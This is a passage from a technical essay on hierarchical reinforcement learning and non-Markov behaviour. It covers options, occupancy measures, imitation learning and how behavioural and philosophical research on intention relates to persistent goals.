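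The belief is a sufficient summary only if the observer has the right model. Suppose the agent's options stop after exactly ten steps, but the observer assumes they stop with probability 1/10 at every step. The observer's belief will omit how long the current option has been running, which they need to know to predict when it will stop.

### Agents that see only part of the world

So far we have assumed that the agent sees the whole state. Many agents can't, and they have to rely on memory, like a person who avoids a door they remember was locked. Their next move depends on the past even when they are not in the middle of an option.

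Murphy (2026), in *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL*, treats memory and persistent goals together. The agent has a memory z and a goal g, which replace the state and the active option. At each step:

1. The agent uses z and g to choose an action and to decide whether this action will complete the goal.
2. The world changes, and the agent receives a new observation.
3. The agent updates z from the old memory, the action and the observation.
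4. If it has not declared the goal complete, it keeps g. If it has, it selects a new goal based on the updated memory.

The last step acts as a gate, and while it is closed, the goal persists exactly as an active option does. Murphy contrasts this with drawing a new goal at every step. If the agent declared every goal complete after one step, the goal would add no memory of its own, just as one-step options add none. The agent would still remember the locked door, because z would carry over from step to step. Murphy warns that a learning agent may come to declare every goal complete immediately, or never declare any complete, and suggests discouraging this with a minimum duration or a penalty for deliberation.

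The world's full state, the agent's memory z and its goal g together form a Markov process. The agent can't see the world's full state, however, so it needs z and g to be a sufficient summary by themselves. According to Murphy, this requires that histories leading to the same z and g give the same probabilities of future observations and rewards, whatever actions the agent takes. This holds exactly if z is the agent's correct probability for each possible state of the world, given everything it has observed and done. If z is a learned summary, such as the internal state of a neural network, it holds only approximately.

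The result about stopping points also holds when memory replaces the state. The agent's memory when one goal ends and its choice of the next goal determine the probabilities of what it will remember when the next goal ends, how long that goal will take and how much reward the agent will earn. The world's states at those moments would usually not form a Markov chain on their own. In older hierarchical hidden Markov models, starting a new upper-level state reset the level below. Murphy removes the reset because an agent should not forget what it knows about the world whenever it changes goals.

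### How far back the past matters

Sometimes a fixed number of past states is enough. Predicting the agent that kept moving in its first direction along a line took only one earlier position. *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (2012) studies when the last k states suffice. For a chain with N elements, its test for whether they suffice from every starting distribution takes on the order of Nᵏ⁺¹ steps. The corridor's pair process has 8 elements, so testing a window of three cells takes about 4,000 steps and testing a window of ten takes about 8.6 billion. No fixed window is enough in the corridor, so the test would fail at every window length.

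Even so, the influence of the distant past usually fades quickly. Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, measure dependence by mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one element of a sequence reduces the uncertainty about another. Consider a finite Markov chain that can get from any element to any other and does not cycle with a fixed period. They prove that the mutual information between elements τ steps apart eventually falls roughly as

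I(τ) ≈ C |λ₂|^(2τ),

where C is a constant and λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the chain's transition matrix. Its size is less than 1, so the decay is exponential. They extend the exponential decay to hidden Markov models, in which an observer sees only some output of the chain. A hierarchy with finitely many states, levels and Markov options fits this description, with the pair process as the hidden chain and the state as its output.

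If the chain cycles or can get stuck, the mutual information may level off above zero instead. For example, if an agent's first option never stops, its behaviour may always reveal which option it chose. The corridor agent changes cell at every step, so it alternates between odd and even cells, and this one bit of information persists. The rest of the dependence falls by about a quarter per step on average.

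Mutual information can decay exponentially even though every fixed window fails in the corridor, because the records that hide the active option become exponentially rarer as they get longer. The decay also measures something slightly different from a failure of the Markov property, since distant elements of an ordinary Markov chain share mutual information even though the earlier element adds nothing once the observer knows the current one.

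Unlimited nesting can make dependence fade much more slowly. Lin and Tegmark analyse a simple grammar that starts with one symbol and repeatedly replaces every symbol with several new ones, each drawn with probabilities that depend on the symbol being replaced. If each symbol is replaced by two, ten rounds produce 1,024 symbols. Two symbols far apart in the final sequence descend from a common ancestor, and doubling the distance between them typically moves that ancestor back by only one round. Each extra round weakens the dependence by a roughly constant factor, so the mutual information falls as a power of the distance instead of exponentially. If each doubling of the distance halves the mutual information, symbols 1,024 places apart share about a thousandth as much information as neighbours. If each single step halved it, it would fall that far in ten steps.

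A policy that selects several lower policies resembles a grammar rule that replaces one symbol with several. If the number of levels is fixed, the pair process is finite and the decay is eventually exponential. If policies can call one another to any depth, the list of active options can be arbitrarily long, and a finite pair process may no longer exist. Murphy drew the same distinction in 2002 between hierarchical hidden Markov models, whose depth is fixed, and context-free grammars, which allow unbounded recursion. He also noted that the time needed to infer the hidden structure grows linearly with the length of the sequence for the fixed hierarchy, but with the cube of the length for the grammar.

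Lin and Tegmark found roughly power-law decay in English and French text, a Bach partita and human DNA. They take this as evidence against Markov and hidden Markov models of such sequences. But a finite record can't rule out a fixed hierarchy with many levels. If some of its options last about ten steps, others a hundred and others a thousand, their exponential decays can add up to an approximate power law over the whole range the record covers.

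## Could a memoryless policy do the same job?

The repairs so far changed what the observer recorded. One can also look for a Markov policy to replace the agent and do the hierarchical policy's job without options or memory. Some Markov policy can always match the discounted number of times the hierarchical policy takes each action in each state, and it earns the same expected reward. But a Markov policy may do much worse when the job is to travel somewhere and come back.

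### The occupancy theorem

The discounted occupancy of a state and action is the expected number of times the agent takes that action in that state, with later steps discounted:

d(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

Let d(s) be the sum of d(s, a) over all actions, which is the discounted number of visits to s. Now take any policy, however its choices depend on history, and any starting distribution p₀. The Markov policy

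π′(a | s) = d(s, a) / d(s)

has exactly the same occupancy as the original policy. In states that the agent never reaches, π′ may choose anything. *The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of lecture notes on reinforcement learning theory, gives the result in this form. The proof takes three steps.

1. Each visit to s′ either starts the record or follows an action in some earlier state. Therefore d(s′) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ d(s, a) P(s′ | s, a), where the sum runs over all states s and actions a. This flow equation holds even if the agent uses its whole history, because the world's next state depends only on s and a.
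2. By the definition of π′, d(s, a) equals d(s) π′(a | s). Substituting this into the flow equation gives d(s′) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ d(s) π′(a | s) P(s′ | s, a). The state occupancy of π′ satisfies the same equation.
3. The equation has only one solution. If there were two, the total absolute difference between them would be at most γ times itself, and since γ is less than 1, it must be zero. The two policies therefore visit each state equally often. Multiplying by π′(a | s) shows that they also take each action equally often.

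*A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes* (Derman and Strauch, 1966) proves an older version of the result, in which the memoryless agent can use the time step as well as the current state. This agent takes each action with the probability that the original agent would take it, given only the state and the time. If the two agents have the same state–action probabilities at one step, they have the same state probabilities at the next, and therefore the same state–action probabilities there too. By induction, these probabilities match at every step.

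The corridor agent gives an example of such a rule. Suppose it starts in cell 1 with option R. It can't reach cell 5 before step 4, so if it is in cell 3 at step 2 or step 4, R is still active and the rule makes it move right with probability 0.8. If it is in cell 3 at step 6, it may already have reached cell 5 and turned round, so the probability drops to about 0.39. The probability eventually settles at 1/2. The discounted theorem combines the probabilities from all steps into one, weighting each step by γᵗ and by the chance that the agent is in cell 3 at that step.

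The matching policy therefore depends on where the agent starts, a point stressed in the lecture notes. At γ = 0.9, the policy that matches a corridor agent starting in cell 1 moves right from cell 3 with probability about 0.58. For an agent starting in cell 5, the probability is about 0.42, so no single Markov policy matches both.

The usual reference for the theorem is Martin Puterman's textbook on Markov decision processes, which *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) cites for the correspondence between Markov policies and discounted occupancies. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) includes policies over options among the non-Markov policies that motivate its analysis. In *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs* (2023), Laroche and Tachet Des Combes extend the result from countable to continuous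 states and actions, and say that technical difficulties had previously prevented this. But *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) credits discounted versions for a broad class of continuous spaces to Piunovskiy in 1997 and to Feinberg and Rothblum in 2012. Laroche and Tachet Des Combes also show that the equivalence can fail for undiscounted occupancies when the expected number of visits is infinite.

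### Long-run averages

Without discounting, we can instead measure the fraction of all steps the agent spends in each state taking each action. The theorem then needs extra conditions.

Suppose an agent starts in room A, where it can stay or leave for room B, and it can't return from B. At the start it tosses a coin. On heads it selects an option that stays in A forever, and on tails it leaves at once. Averaged over the toss, it spends half its time in each room. No Markov policy can do this, because an agent following one either never leaves A or has a positive probability of leaving at each step, in which case it eventually moves to B and stays there.

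With discounting, a matching memoryless policy exists. At γ = 0.9 it leaves A with probability 1/11 at each step, and at γ = 0.99 with probability 1/101. As γ approaches 1, this probability falls to zero, and an agent with zero probability of leaving stays in A forever.

The problem arises when an agent can end up for good in either of two places. Derman and Strauch report a sufficient condition, from Derman's earlier work, for a matching Markov policy to exist: under every Markov policy that makes a fixed choice in each state, there is at most one set of states that the agent can settle in permanently. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, call such a world unichain. They give the matching policy by the same formula, with long-run frequencies in place of d. If the world isn't unichain, a single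 Markov policy may not match those frequencies, but adding a toss like the one above is enough. Strauch and Veinott (1966), in *A property of sequential control processes*, recall Derman's result that, for criteria based on long-run frequencies, it is enough to consider agents that pick a fixed Markov policy at random at the start and keep to it.

The frequencies must also converge. If an agent spends 1 step in one room, 10 in another, 100 back in the first, and so on, it has no long-run frequencies, because the fraction of time it has spent in each room keeps rising and falling. In a finite hierarchy of Markov options, the frequencies always converge because the pair process is a finite Markov chain.

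When there are infinitely many states, long-run frequencies may not determine average cost. Altman and Shwartz (1991), in *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies*, give the example of an agent that moves one cell further along an endless corridor at every step. Its long-run frequency is zero in every cell, even if each step has a cost of 1. They also prove that Markov policies can match every set of frequencies that adds up to 1, provided that under each Markov policy the agent reaches a single recurrent set of states in finite expected time.

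### What this means for reward

If the reward r(s, a) depends only on the current state and action, the expected discounted reward is

Σ r(s, a) d(s, a),

summed over all states and actions. Two policies with the same occupancy therefore earn the same. Whatever a hierarchical policy earns from a given start, some Markov policy earns too, so a hierarchy can't raise the best attainable value. In a finite MDP, one Markov policy is in fact best from every starting state at once, and it needs no random choices. Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can ultimately do "just as well with primitive actions".

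The argument extends beyond ordinary rewards. Colaço Carr and colleagues study agents judged by pairwise preferences between one policy's state–action pairs and another's. These preferences can be circular, with a preferred to b, b to c and c to a, so there may be no reward function that represents them. The comparison still depends only on the two policies' occupancies, so in unichain worlds Markov policies do as well as history-dependent ones.

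If an agent sees only part of the world, the state in the theorem must contain more information than the current observation. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses a "superstate" produced by the history, in a model where the current superstate and action determine the probabilities of the next superstate. The same flow argument then applies to policies that depend only on the superstate.

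A memoryless policy can do worse when the reward depends on the order of events. Suppose the corridor agent earns 1 only if it goes from cell 1 to cell 5 and back within eight steps. With one option that goes right until cell 5 and another that then goes left until cell 1, it succeeds every time. A Markov policy must go right from cells 2, 3 and 4 on the way out and left from the same cells on the way back. If it goes right from a cell with probability p, it makes both moves correctly with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. Over the three cells, its chance of completing the trip is at most 1/64. Adding one bit to the state, for whether the agent has been to cell 5, would remove the disadvantage.

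A related exception arises when the objective concerns a single trial instead of an average over many. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (2022) considers an agent that should spread its visits as evenly as possible within one trial. An agent that remembers its path can head for places it hasn't visited, but a Markov policy generally can't achieve the most even spread possible. The paper also proves that finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard, so no known method solves every such problem efficiently.

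### Why use a hierarchy anyway?

The theorem guarantees that a good Markov policy exists, but an agent still has to find it. Options can speed up the search, as they did when Sutton and colleagues planned routes to a hallway in the four-room world.

That was a favourable case, because the options led straight to the goal. Sutton and colleagues then moved the goal to the middle of a room. The hallway options take the agent only to hallways, so the planner used single actions as well. Accurate values spread from the goal by one cell per round for the first two rounds, then reached a hallway and spread a room at a time. By the fourth round, the planner had close to the correct value for every cell. With single actions alone, only cells within three steps of the goal would have had values above zero by then.

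Each round could also take less computation. In the hallway task, the planner had to consider only two options per cell instead of four actions, and each option had two possible outcomes instead of four.

Options also helped agents that learned by trial and error. Starting in the upper left-hand corner, agents with hallway options reached either goal much sooner than agents with only single actions, even on the first attempt. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, an agent with only hallway options did worse than the others in the long term. It found the goal only by chance while moving between hallways.

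These gains depend on the choice of options. Sutton and colleagues cite work by Hauskrecht and others in which extra options slowed planning when the initial value estimates were too optimistic. Considering too many options can also take more time than the options save.

### A corridor agent without memory

We can see what the theorem leaves out by constructing a Markov policy that matches the corridor agent's action frequencies in each cell. In the earlier counts, the agent moves right on 84 + 16 = 100 of its 185 visits to cell 2, so the matching policy moves right there with probability 100/185 = 20/37. The same calculation gives a probability of 1/2 in cell 3 and 17/37 in cell 4.

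This corridor isn't unichain, since an agent that always goes left from cell 2 and right from cell 4 can get stuck at either end. The match works anyway, because under this particular policy the agent can get from any cell to any other, so only one set of long-run frequencies satisfies the flow equations.

Instead of heading for one end and then the other, the memoryless agent drifts weakly towards the middle from both sides. To find how long it takes to cross, let Tᵢ be the average number of steps it needs to get from cell i to cell i + 1 for the first time, and let pᵢ be its probability of moving right from cell i. After a wrong move it must come back from cell i − 1 before it can try again, so

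Tᵢ = [1 + (1 − pᵢ) Tᵢ₋₁] / pᵢ.

From cell 1 the move takes 1 step. From cells 2, 3 and 4 it takes 2.7, 4.7 and 7.7 steps respectively, so the whole crossing takes about 16.1. For the hierarchical agent with R active, the same moves take 1, 1.5, 1.63 and 1.66 steps, and the crossing takes about 5.8.

| | Hierarchical agent | Memoryless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to cells 1 to 5 in 740 steps | 85, 185, 200, 185, 85 | 85, 185, 200, 185, 85 |
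| Moves right from cells 2, 3 and 4 | 100, 100, 85 | 100, 100, 85 |
| Chance of going straight from cell 1 to cell 5 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Average steps from cell 1 to cell 5 | 5.8 | 16.1 |
| Round trips in 740 steps | 64 | 23 |
| Uncertainty about the next move, given the history (bits) | 0.56 | 0.77 |

(Counts are long-run averages.)

The memoryless agent visits the end cells just as often, but it tends to return to the end it has just left. Its moves are also harder to predict, because its past gives no information beyond its current cell.

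### What matching frequencies misses

Many methods for copying an expert's behaviour work by matching occupancies. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2025) traces this approach to Ho and Ermon and justifies it by a one-to-one correspondence between policies and occupancies. The correspondence holds among Markov policies, at least in the states they visit, but Luo and Pappas (2026) note in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* that it fails once history-dependent policies are allowed. As a result, a learner that matches the corridor agent's occupancy perfectly may still have learned to wander.

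Inverse reinforcement learning has the same limitation when it matches average features, such as the share of time an agent spends near a wall. If each feature depends only on the current state and action, the occupancy determines its average. A method that uses only these averages must infer the same reward for the purposeful traveller and the wanderer.

Some methods match only how often the expert visits each state. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) warns that this doesn't ensure similar behaviour. Other methods match how often the expert moves from each state to each other state. Even this doesn't distinguish the two corridor agents, because every move succeeds, so the transitions give the same information as the actions. Sequences of three cells do distinguish them. After moving from cell 2 to cell 3, the hierarchical agent continues to cell 4 with probability 0.704, and the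 memoryless agent does so with probability 0.5.

An observer who keeps the whole sequence can tell them apart fairly quickly. If the observer knows both models, each step the hierarchical agent takes provides on average about 0.21 bits of evidence for the correct model, the difference between the uncertainties in the table. Fifty steps provide about 10 bits, or odds of about 1,000 to 1.

Order matters in practice when a robot must learn a task with several stages from a video. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines methods that reward a learner for producing frames similar to those in a demonstration. One common method, optimal transport, pairs the learner's frames with the demonstrator's to minimise the total distance between them, whatever their order. In the paper's counterexample, a learner that visits the subgoals in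 reverse scores as well as one that visits them in the right order. Dynamic time warping keeps the pairs in order, but the learner can wait at an intermediate subgoal until the last few frames and still score highly.

Their alternative, ORCA, rewards the learner at each step according to the probability that it is at the final subgoal and has covered all the earlier ones in order. In simulated manipulation tasks where the demonstration's timing differed from the learner's, ORCA achieved an average return of 0.50, scaled by the expert's, compared with 0.11 for the best frame-matching method. In tasks with a simulated humanoid, returns rose from 6.55 to 43.3.

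Another remedy is to include intentions in the occupancy. In *IDIL*, Seo and Unhelkar (2024) point out that several models of an expert with changing intentions can share the same state–action occupancy, so they count how often each state and action occurs together with the current and previous intentions. In the corridor, these counts would separate the moves made under R from those made under L. Recordings rarely include intentions, so Seo and Unhelkar have to infer them from the sequence of states and actions.

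Matching the probability of every possible sequence would capture all of this, but it can require an impractical amount of data. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) constructs experts that always take the same action until the last step, when their choice can depend on everything that came before. With S states and H steps, (S − 1)^(H−1) − 1 demonstrations may not be enough to copy such an expert. For three states and 21 steps, that is more than a million demonstrations. In a hierarchy with a few Markov options, the past can affect behaviour in far fewer ways.

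## Does dependence on the past show that an agent has intentions?

Dependence on the past does not by itself show that an agent has intentions, even though Bui and colleagues explain non-Markov behaviour by an agent's "intermediate intentions". The next position of a sliding puck depends on its earlier positions, and a puck has no intentions. Conversely, a robot that always heads for the same goal may choose every move from its current position alone. Dependence on the past does rule out an agent that decides everything from the current state. Experiments can then narrow down how the past affects the agent's current behaviour.

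### What an active option shares with an intention

Bui and colleagues base their use of the word "intention" on persistence. A policy in their hierarchy runs until the agent reaches its goal or the attempt fails. They note that this fits Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's 1990 account of intention as choice plus commitment, in which an intention can end without success. In the eight-room building, someone who means to leave a room by the south door may go out by the east door instead, and the room policy stops whichever door they use. An observer who tracks the agent's position can then judge whether its next policy is a recovery from failure or the next stage of a plan.

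*Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) recalls three kinds of commitment that Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff distinguished in 1991. Each corresponds roughly to a stopping rule:

- A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. Its option stops only at the goal.
- A single-minded agent also gives up when it believes that success is impossible. The docking option that stops when the charger is out of sight is close to this.
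- An open-minded agent also gives up when it no longer wants the goal. An agent that interrupts an option when a better one is available behaves in much this way.

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave intentions a larger role in 1987. *Intention beyond desire* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) summarises his view. People can have conflicting desires, but they must not intend conflicting things. Forming an intention settles what to do, and people don't reconsider it without a reason. They can then plan further around that intention, even for a distant future whose details are still open.

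An active option does some of what an intention does. While it runs, the agent does not choose again. An upper-level policy also restricts the policies below it, since an agent leaving by the south entrance won't select a wing policy that takes it out by the north. But an option has no influence before it starts. Someone who intends to catch a train at six will turn down an invitation for half past five, and will arrange to meet a friend at the other end. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* stresses that agents use commitments in this way, as assumptions for further plans, and adds that they commit to when they will act as well as to what they will do. Nothing in the definition of an option makes an agent refuse one option because of another that it will run later. A modeller could build such scheduling into the upper-level policy, but it would not follow from the options' persistence.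 In the model of Bui and colleagues, top-level plans can't conflict in this way, because the agent has only one at a time.

Options also differ from intentions in what counts as success. Cheng and colleagues repeat an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Tom plans to poison his uncle, but on the way to buy the poison he accidentally runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Tom gets what he wanted but does not carry out his intention. An option whose stopping rule depends only on the state would end in the same way whether Tom poisoned his uncle or ran him over, because the uncle is dead in both cases.

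The everyday concept of intention also includes more than the concept of an option. Malle and Knobe (2001), in *Desire and Intention*, propose that people distinguish intentions from desires by their content, their function in reasoning and the degree of commitment. Deliberation starts with desires and results in an intention, which is a decision. An active option involves commitment, but it may have been selected at random, without deliberation. When researchers call an option an intention, they mean a course of action that serves a goal and persists.

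### Intentions without memory

Some definitions of intention don't require any memory. In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) study whether an agent acted towards a particular outcome, such as a car hitting a pedestrian. Their agents have Markov policies that take a fixed action in each state.

Let P_π be the probability that the agent's policy leads to the outcome from the current state. Let P_max and P_min be the highest and lowest probabilities among all the policies considered for comparison. The intention-quotient is

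ρ = (P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

A ρ of 1 means that no policy would make the outcome more likely, and 0 means that none would make it less likely. The denominator is the scope of agency. When it is small, the agent had little influence over the outcome, so ρ is weak evidence.

In an example from Cano Córdoba and colleagues, a simulated car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road where a parked truck blocks the view. Over the recorded trajectory, the average quotient was 0.73, but the scope of agency was only 0.18, too low for a conclusion. They then varied the road, the visibility and the pedestrian's caution. Over 21 trajectories, including the original, the quotient was 0.84 and the scope of agency 0.50, which met their thresholds for evidence of intentional behaviour. Two other driving policies had quotients of 0.53 and 0.14. All three policies were Markov, so an agent can meet this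 definition even if an observer who knows the current state can't predict its next move any better by also knowing its past.

The definition can also classify aimless wandering as intentional if the outcome has no deadline. The memoryless agent in the five-cell corridor eventually reaches both ends with probability 1. Since other policies could avoid either end forever, its quotient is 1 for reaching each end. A deadline makes the results more sensible. If the agent must get from cell 1 to cell 5 within four steps, the best policy always succeeds and the worst never does, so each agent's quotient is its chance of going straight there, which is 0.51 for the hierarchical agent and 0.12 for the memoryless one.

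Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim to offer only incomplete evidence of intention, partly because their model leaves out the agent's beliefs. A driver who believes the road is clear doesn't intend a collision, even if their driving is well suited to causing one. The model also leaves out how an agent reconsiders its intentions over time, which Bratman, and Cohen and Levesque, treat as central to commitment. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) develops the same two measures as a way to assign responsibility after autonomous systems cause harm.

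### Do people keep a goal when a better one appears?

Cheng and colleagues tested whether people commit to a goal without being told to. In their first experiment, 50 students moved a hungry figure across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two equally distant restaurants. The instructions were to get there quickly and in as few steps as possible. At every step, the figure had a 10% chance of drifting into a neighbouring cell.

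In the tenth and last trial, the program deliberately pushed the figure the opposite way when a player first moved towards one restaurant and away from the other. This left the chosen restaurant two steps further away than the other one. Even so, 35 of the 50 players went to their original choice. The researchers also ran a simulated agent that calculated the expected reward from both restaurants at every step and kept no record of its earlier choice. In 50 runs, it never went to the restaurant it had first chosen.

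The players' moves therefore depended on more than the figure's position. A record of past positions would have misled an observer, because the only movement that suggested a destination was towards the restaurant that most players then ignored. The observer would have needed the key presses as well. After the drift left the figure two cells from where the players meant it to be, they changed their route to reach the same destination. They weren't simply running through a planned sequence of keys, which would have taken the figure to the wrong place.

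An agent with one option for each restaurant, each running until the agent arrives, would do the same. So would someone who didn't think two steps were worth a new decision, especially since every player received the same bonus. The first experiment therefore supports persistence, but not the rest of Bratman's account.

A second experiment is harder to explain by persistence alone. Twenty people sometimes came to a crossroads where one path led to only one of two restaurants and the other, equally short, left both reachable. They took the path to a single restaurant 86% of the time when the crossroads was four steps from the start, and 80% of the time when it was six steps away. An agent that was only running an option, and chose at random between equally short paths to its goal, would not prefer the more restrictive path. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people close off alternatives to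 protect a commitment from distraction.

In an online replication, researchers paid 61 people a bonus for efficiency. The preference was weaker, at 64%, and it disappeared when the researchers moved the restaurants so that each path led to both. When the crossroads came at the start, people took the restrictive path only 34% of the time, as if they wanted to keep their options open until they had decided.

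In a final experiment, two targets were always on the screen, and a new one appeared whenever the player reached one of them. Players then tended to go to the remaining target, even if the new one was just as close. This suggests they had chosen their next goal before finishing the current one, which is closer to Bratman's idea of planning ahead than anything a single active option can do.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, repeated the first experiment with 50 new players, and 56% kept to the original restaurant. In the nine trials with random drift, players ended up at the worse restaurant only 1.8% of the time. Carelessness is therefore an unlikely explanation, although in most of those trials the original restaurant was still the better choice, so players lost nothing by keeping to it.

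Players were more persistent when they had company. The share who kept their goal rose to 92% when another person played on the same board, and to 88% when a program did so and players believed it was a person. It was 86% when someone sat in the room reading a book. These social conditions are not part of the game's state, so an observer who recorded only the game would miss a factor that changes how strongly behaviour depends on the past.

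People could also give up a goal for a reason. When a player and the program headed for the same restaurant at the same moment, the player stuck with that goal in 77% of cases, compared with about 97% when one of them had shown its choice first.

An option keeps running by default, but keeping an intention may take people some effort. *The Compass of Commitment*, a review, argues that people have to use cognitive control to stabilise their intentions, for example by suppressing distractions. In *The development of commitment* (2025), Zhai, Cheng and colleagues report that, among 50 Chinese children, the six-year-olds kept to a future goal when a better opportunity appeared but the five-year-olds did not. They also report that children with better attentional control were more committed.

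### Other causes of dependence on the past

The experimenters knew what the players were trying to reach, but an observer who has only a record of behaviour also has to consider causes that involve no intention.

The record may leave out part of the world, as when an observer records a taxi's square but not where its passenger is. Momentum is a special case. If a puck slides without friction and the observer records only its position x, then

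xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (xₜ − xₜ₋₁).

The previous position matters because it reveals the velocity. If the observer adds velocity to the state, the sequence becomes Markov.

Learning also makes behaviour depend on the past. Belkaid, Bousseyrol and colleagues (2020), in *Mice adaptively generate choice variability in a deterministic task*, trained mice to move between three locations for rewards. A mouse couldn't earn two rewards in a row at the same place, so it always had to choose between the other two, and most mice settled into circling. One group then faced a rule that rewarded irregular sequences, and learned to vary its choices. Later, the researchers rewarded every location at random 75% of the time. The first group continued to choose irregularly, while a second group, which came straight from the original training, mostly kept circling. Both groups now had the same locations and reward rule,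 but their earlier training still affected what they did.

Combining records from several agents can make them seem to have memory when none of them do. Suppose ten agents always turn left at a junction and ten always turn right. Each follows a Markov policy, but in the combined record, an agent's left turn at one visit predicts a left turn at its next.

Habits are a more difficult case. Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine argued in 2013 that many habits are sequences of actions that a person or animal selects as a unit and then carries out without checking the result of each step, so the next action depends on how far the sequence has got. On their view, a goal-directed process selects the sequence, so there may be an intention at the upper level even though the person or animal doesn't decide on each movement separately.

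Hierarchical behaviour does not require a hierarchical mechanism. In 2004, Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut trained a recurrent neural network to make coffee and tea in a simulation. In such a network, activity at one step feeds into the next. Both tasks include adding sugar, and the next step depends on the drink. The network learned both tasks without separate units for goals or subtasks. Its internal activity carried the context forward, as an active option would, but nobody had divided that activity into options.

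Even a perfect model of an agent's behaviour may not settle whether to describe the agent by its goal or by its memory. In the five-cell corridor, an observer can say that the agent is heading for cell 5, which describes a goal, or that the last end it visited was cell 1, which describes a memory. After the agent first reaches an end, these statements are always true at the same times, so they give identical predictions at every step. The observer could not distinguish them by recording the agent in the same corridor for longer.

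### Testing whether a sequence is Markov

Before looking for the cause, the observer should check that the past matters at all. The simplest test compares what happens after different previous states. Let n(r, s, s′) be the number of times the record contains r, s and s′ in a row. If the sequence is Markov, the expected number is about

e(r, s, s′) = n(r, s) × n(s, s′) / n(s),

where n(r, s) and n(s, s′) count pairs, and n(s) counts visits to s. The test adds up (n − e)² / e over all the combinations.

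In 740 steps, the hierarchical corridor agent arrives at cell 3 about 100 times from each side. It moves next to cell 4 about 70 times when it came from cell 2, and about 30 times when it came from cell 4. If the sequence were Markov, both numbers would be about 50. The test statistic for cell 3 is about 33, and a Markov sequence would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. About 50 visits to cell 3, which take about 175 steps, would usually be enough to detect the difference.

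A sequence can pass this test without being Markov. Suppose the agent that walks from the house to the fork alternates between the two branches instead of choosing at random. It always reaches the fork from the same cell, so knowing one earlier state doesn't help predict which branch it will take. The observer has to look back over an entire trip to see which branch it took last time.

Looking further back requires more data, because each extra step multiplies the number of possible histories. One solution is to fit models with different amounts of memory to part of the record and compare their predictions on the rest. The usual score is cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. A lower score means better predictions, and a model that memorises chance patterns in the part it was fitted to will do badly on the rest.

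The result also depends on how the observer describes the behaviour. Belkaid and colleagues recorded the left and right turns of the mice that had learned to vary their choices. The previous turn helped to predict the next, but the turn before that added nothing detectable. The sequence of turns therefore looked Markov, though the same finding means that the sequence of locations was not Markov, because two locations define a turn.

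They also fitted a learning model to the choices, and it worked best with a memory of three past choices, though only slightly better than with fewer. When they made the model more realistic by letting it represent the same location in several ways, it needed less memory, so some of the apparent memory had come from the oversimplified model rather than from the mice.

### Mice in a labyrinth

Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, recorded mice in a much larger maze. It has 127 nodes, made up of 63 T-shaped junctions and 64 dead ends, and no loops. The path from the entrance to any dead end passes through six junctions. Each mouse could move freely between its cage and the maze for seven hours in the dark. Ten mice were thirsty and could get water only at one dead end. Another ten had water in the cage,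 but one of them barely entered the maze, leaving 19 mice to analyse.

The researchers divided the mice's time in the maze into three modes: walking directly to the water, walking directly to the exit, and exploring. At many junctions, mice going to the water turn a different way from mice going to the exit, so the mode plays the role of an active option. But the researchers assigned these two modes in hindsight. A walk counted as a trip to the water if it went there without a detour, which makes its turns predictable by definition.

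Comparing how mice travel to the water with how they travel to equivalent places gives better evidence of a goal. One mouse at first took long direct paths to the water no more often than to matching dead ends without water. After about 35 minutes, it suddenly began taking the paths to the water five times as often. Late in the night, about 75% of the thirsty mice's trips from the entrance to the water contained no wrong turn, whereas a mouse choosing at random would make six correct three-way choices in a row only once in 729 attempts.

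Thirsty mice still spent 84% of their time in the maze exploring, and mice that weren't thirsty spent 95%. Rosenberg and colleagues measured how well the past predicts the next move during this exploration. With three equally likely choices, the uncertainty at a junction is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. Their best models reduced it to about 1.24 bits, using histories of about four locations, including the current one.

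Only part of this 0.35-bit reduction is due to history, because the baseline of 1.585 bits ignores both the mouse's location and its past, and the best models used both. A simpler model that used only the mouse's last movement had a cross-entropy of roughly 1.46 bits, about 18% higher than that of the best models. The last movement alone can therefore account for about 0.12 bits of the reduction. The other 0.22 bits combine the effects of location and longer history.

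The mice's tendency to keep going shows more directly that the sequence of nodes isn't Markov. In a maze without loops, a mouse that enters a corridor has to come back the same way. In the long run, the share of its arrivals at a junction from each corridor therefore equals the share of its departures into that corridor. If it chose the three corridors with fixed probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, whatever its past, it would turn back with probability

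p₁² + p₂² + p₃²,

which is at least 1/3. The mice turned back only about one time in six. No set of preferences for particular corridors could produce this without memory.

But this memory needn't involve a goal. Rosenberg and colleagues built a simulated mouse with four turning biases:

1. After coming up the stem of a T-junction, it tends to go on rather than turn back.
2. If it goes on from the stem, it tends to turn the opposite way from its last turn.
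3. After arriving along the bar of the T, it also tends to go on rather than turn back.
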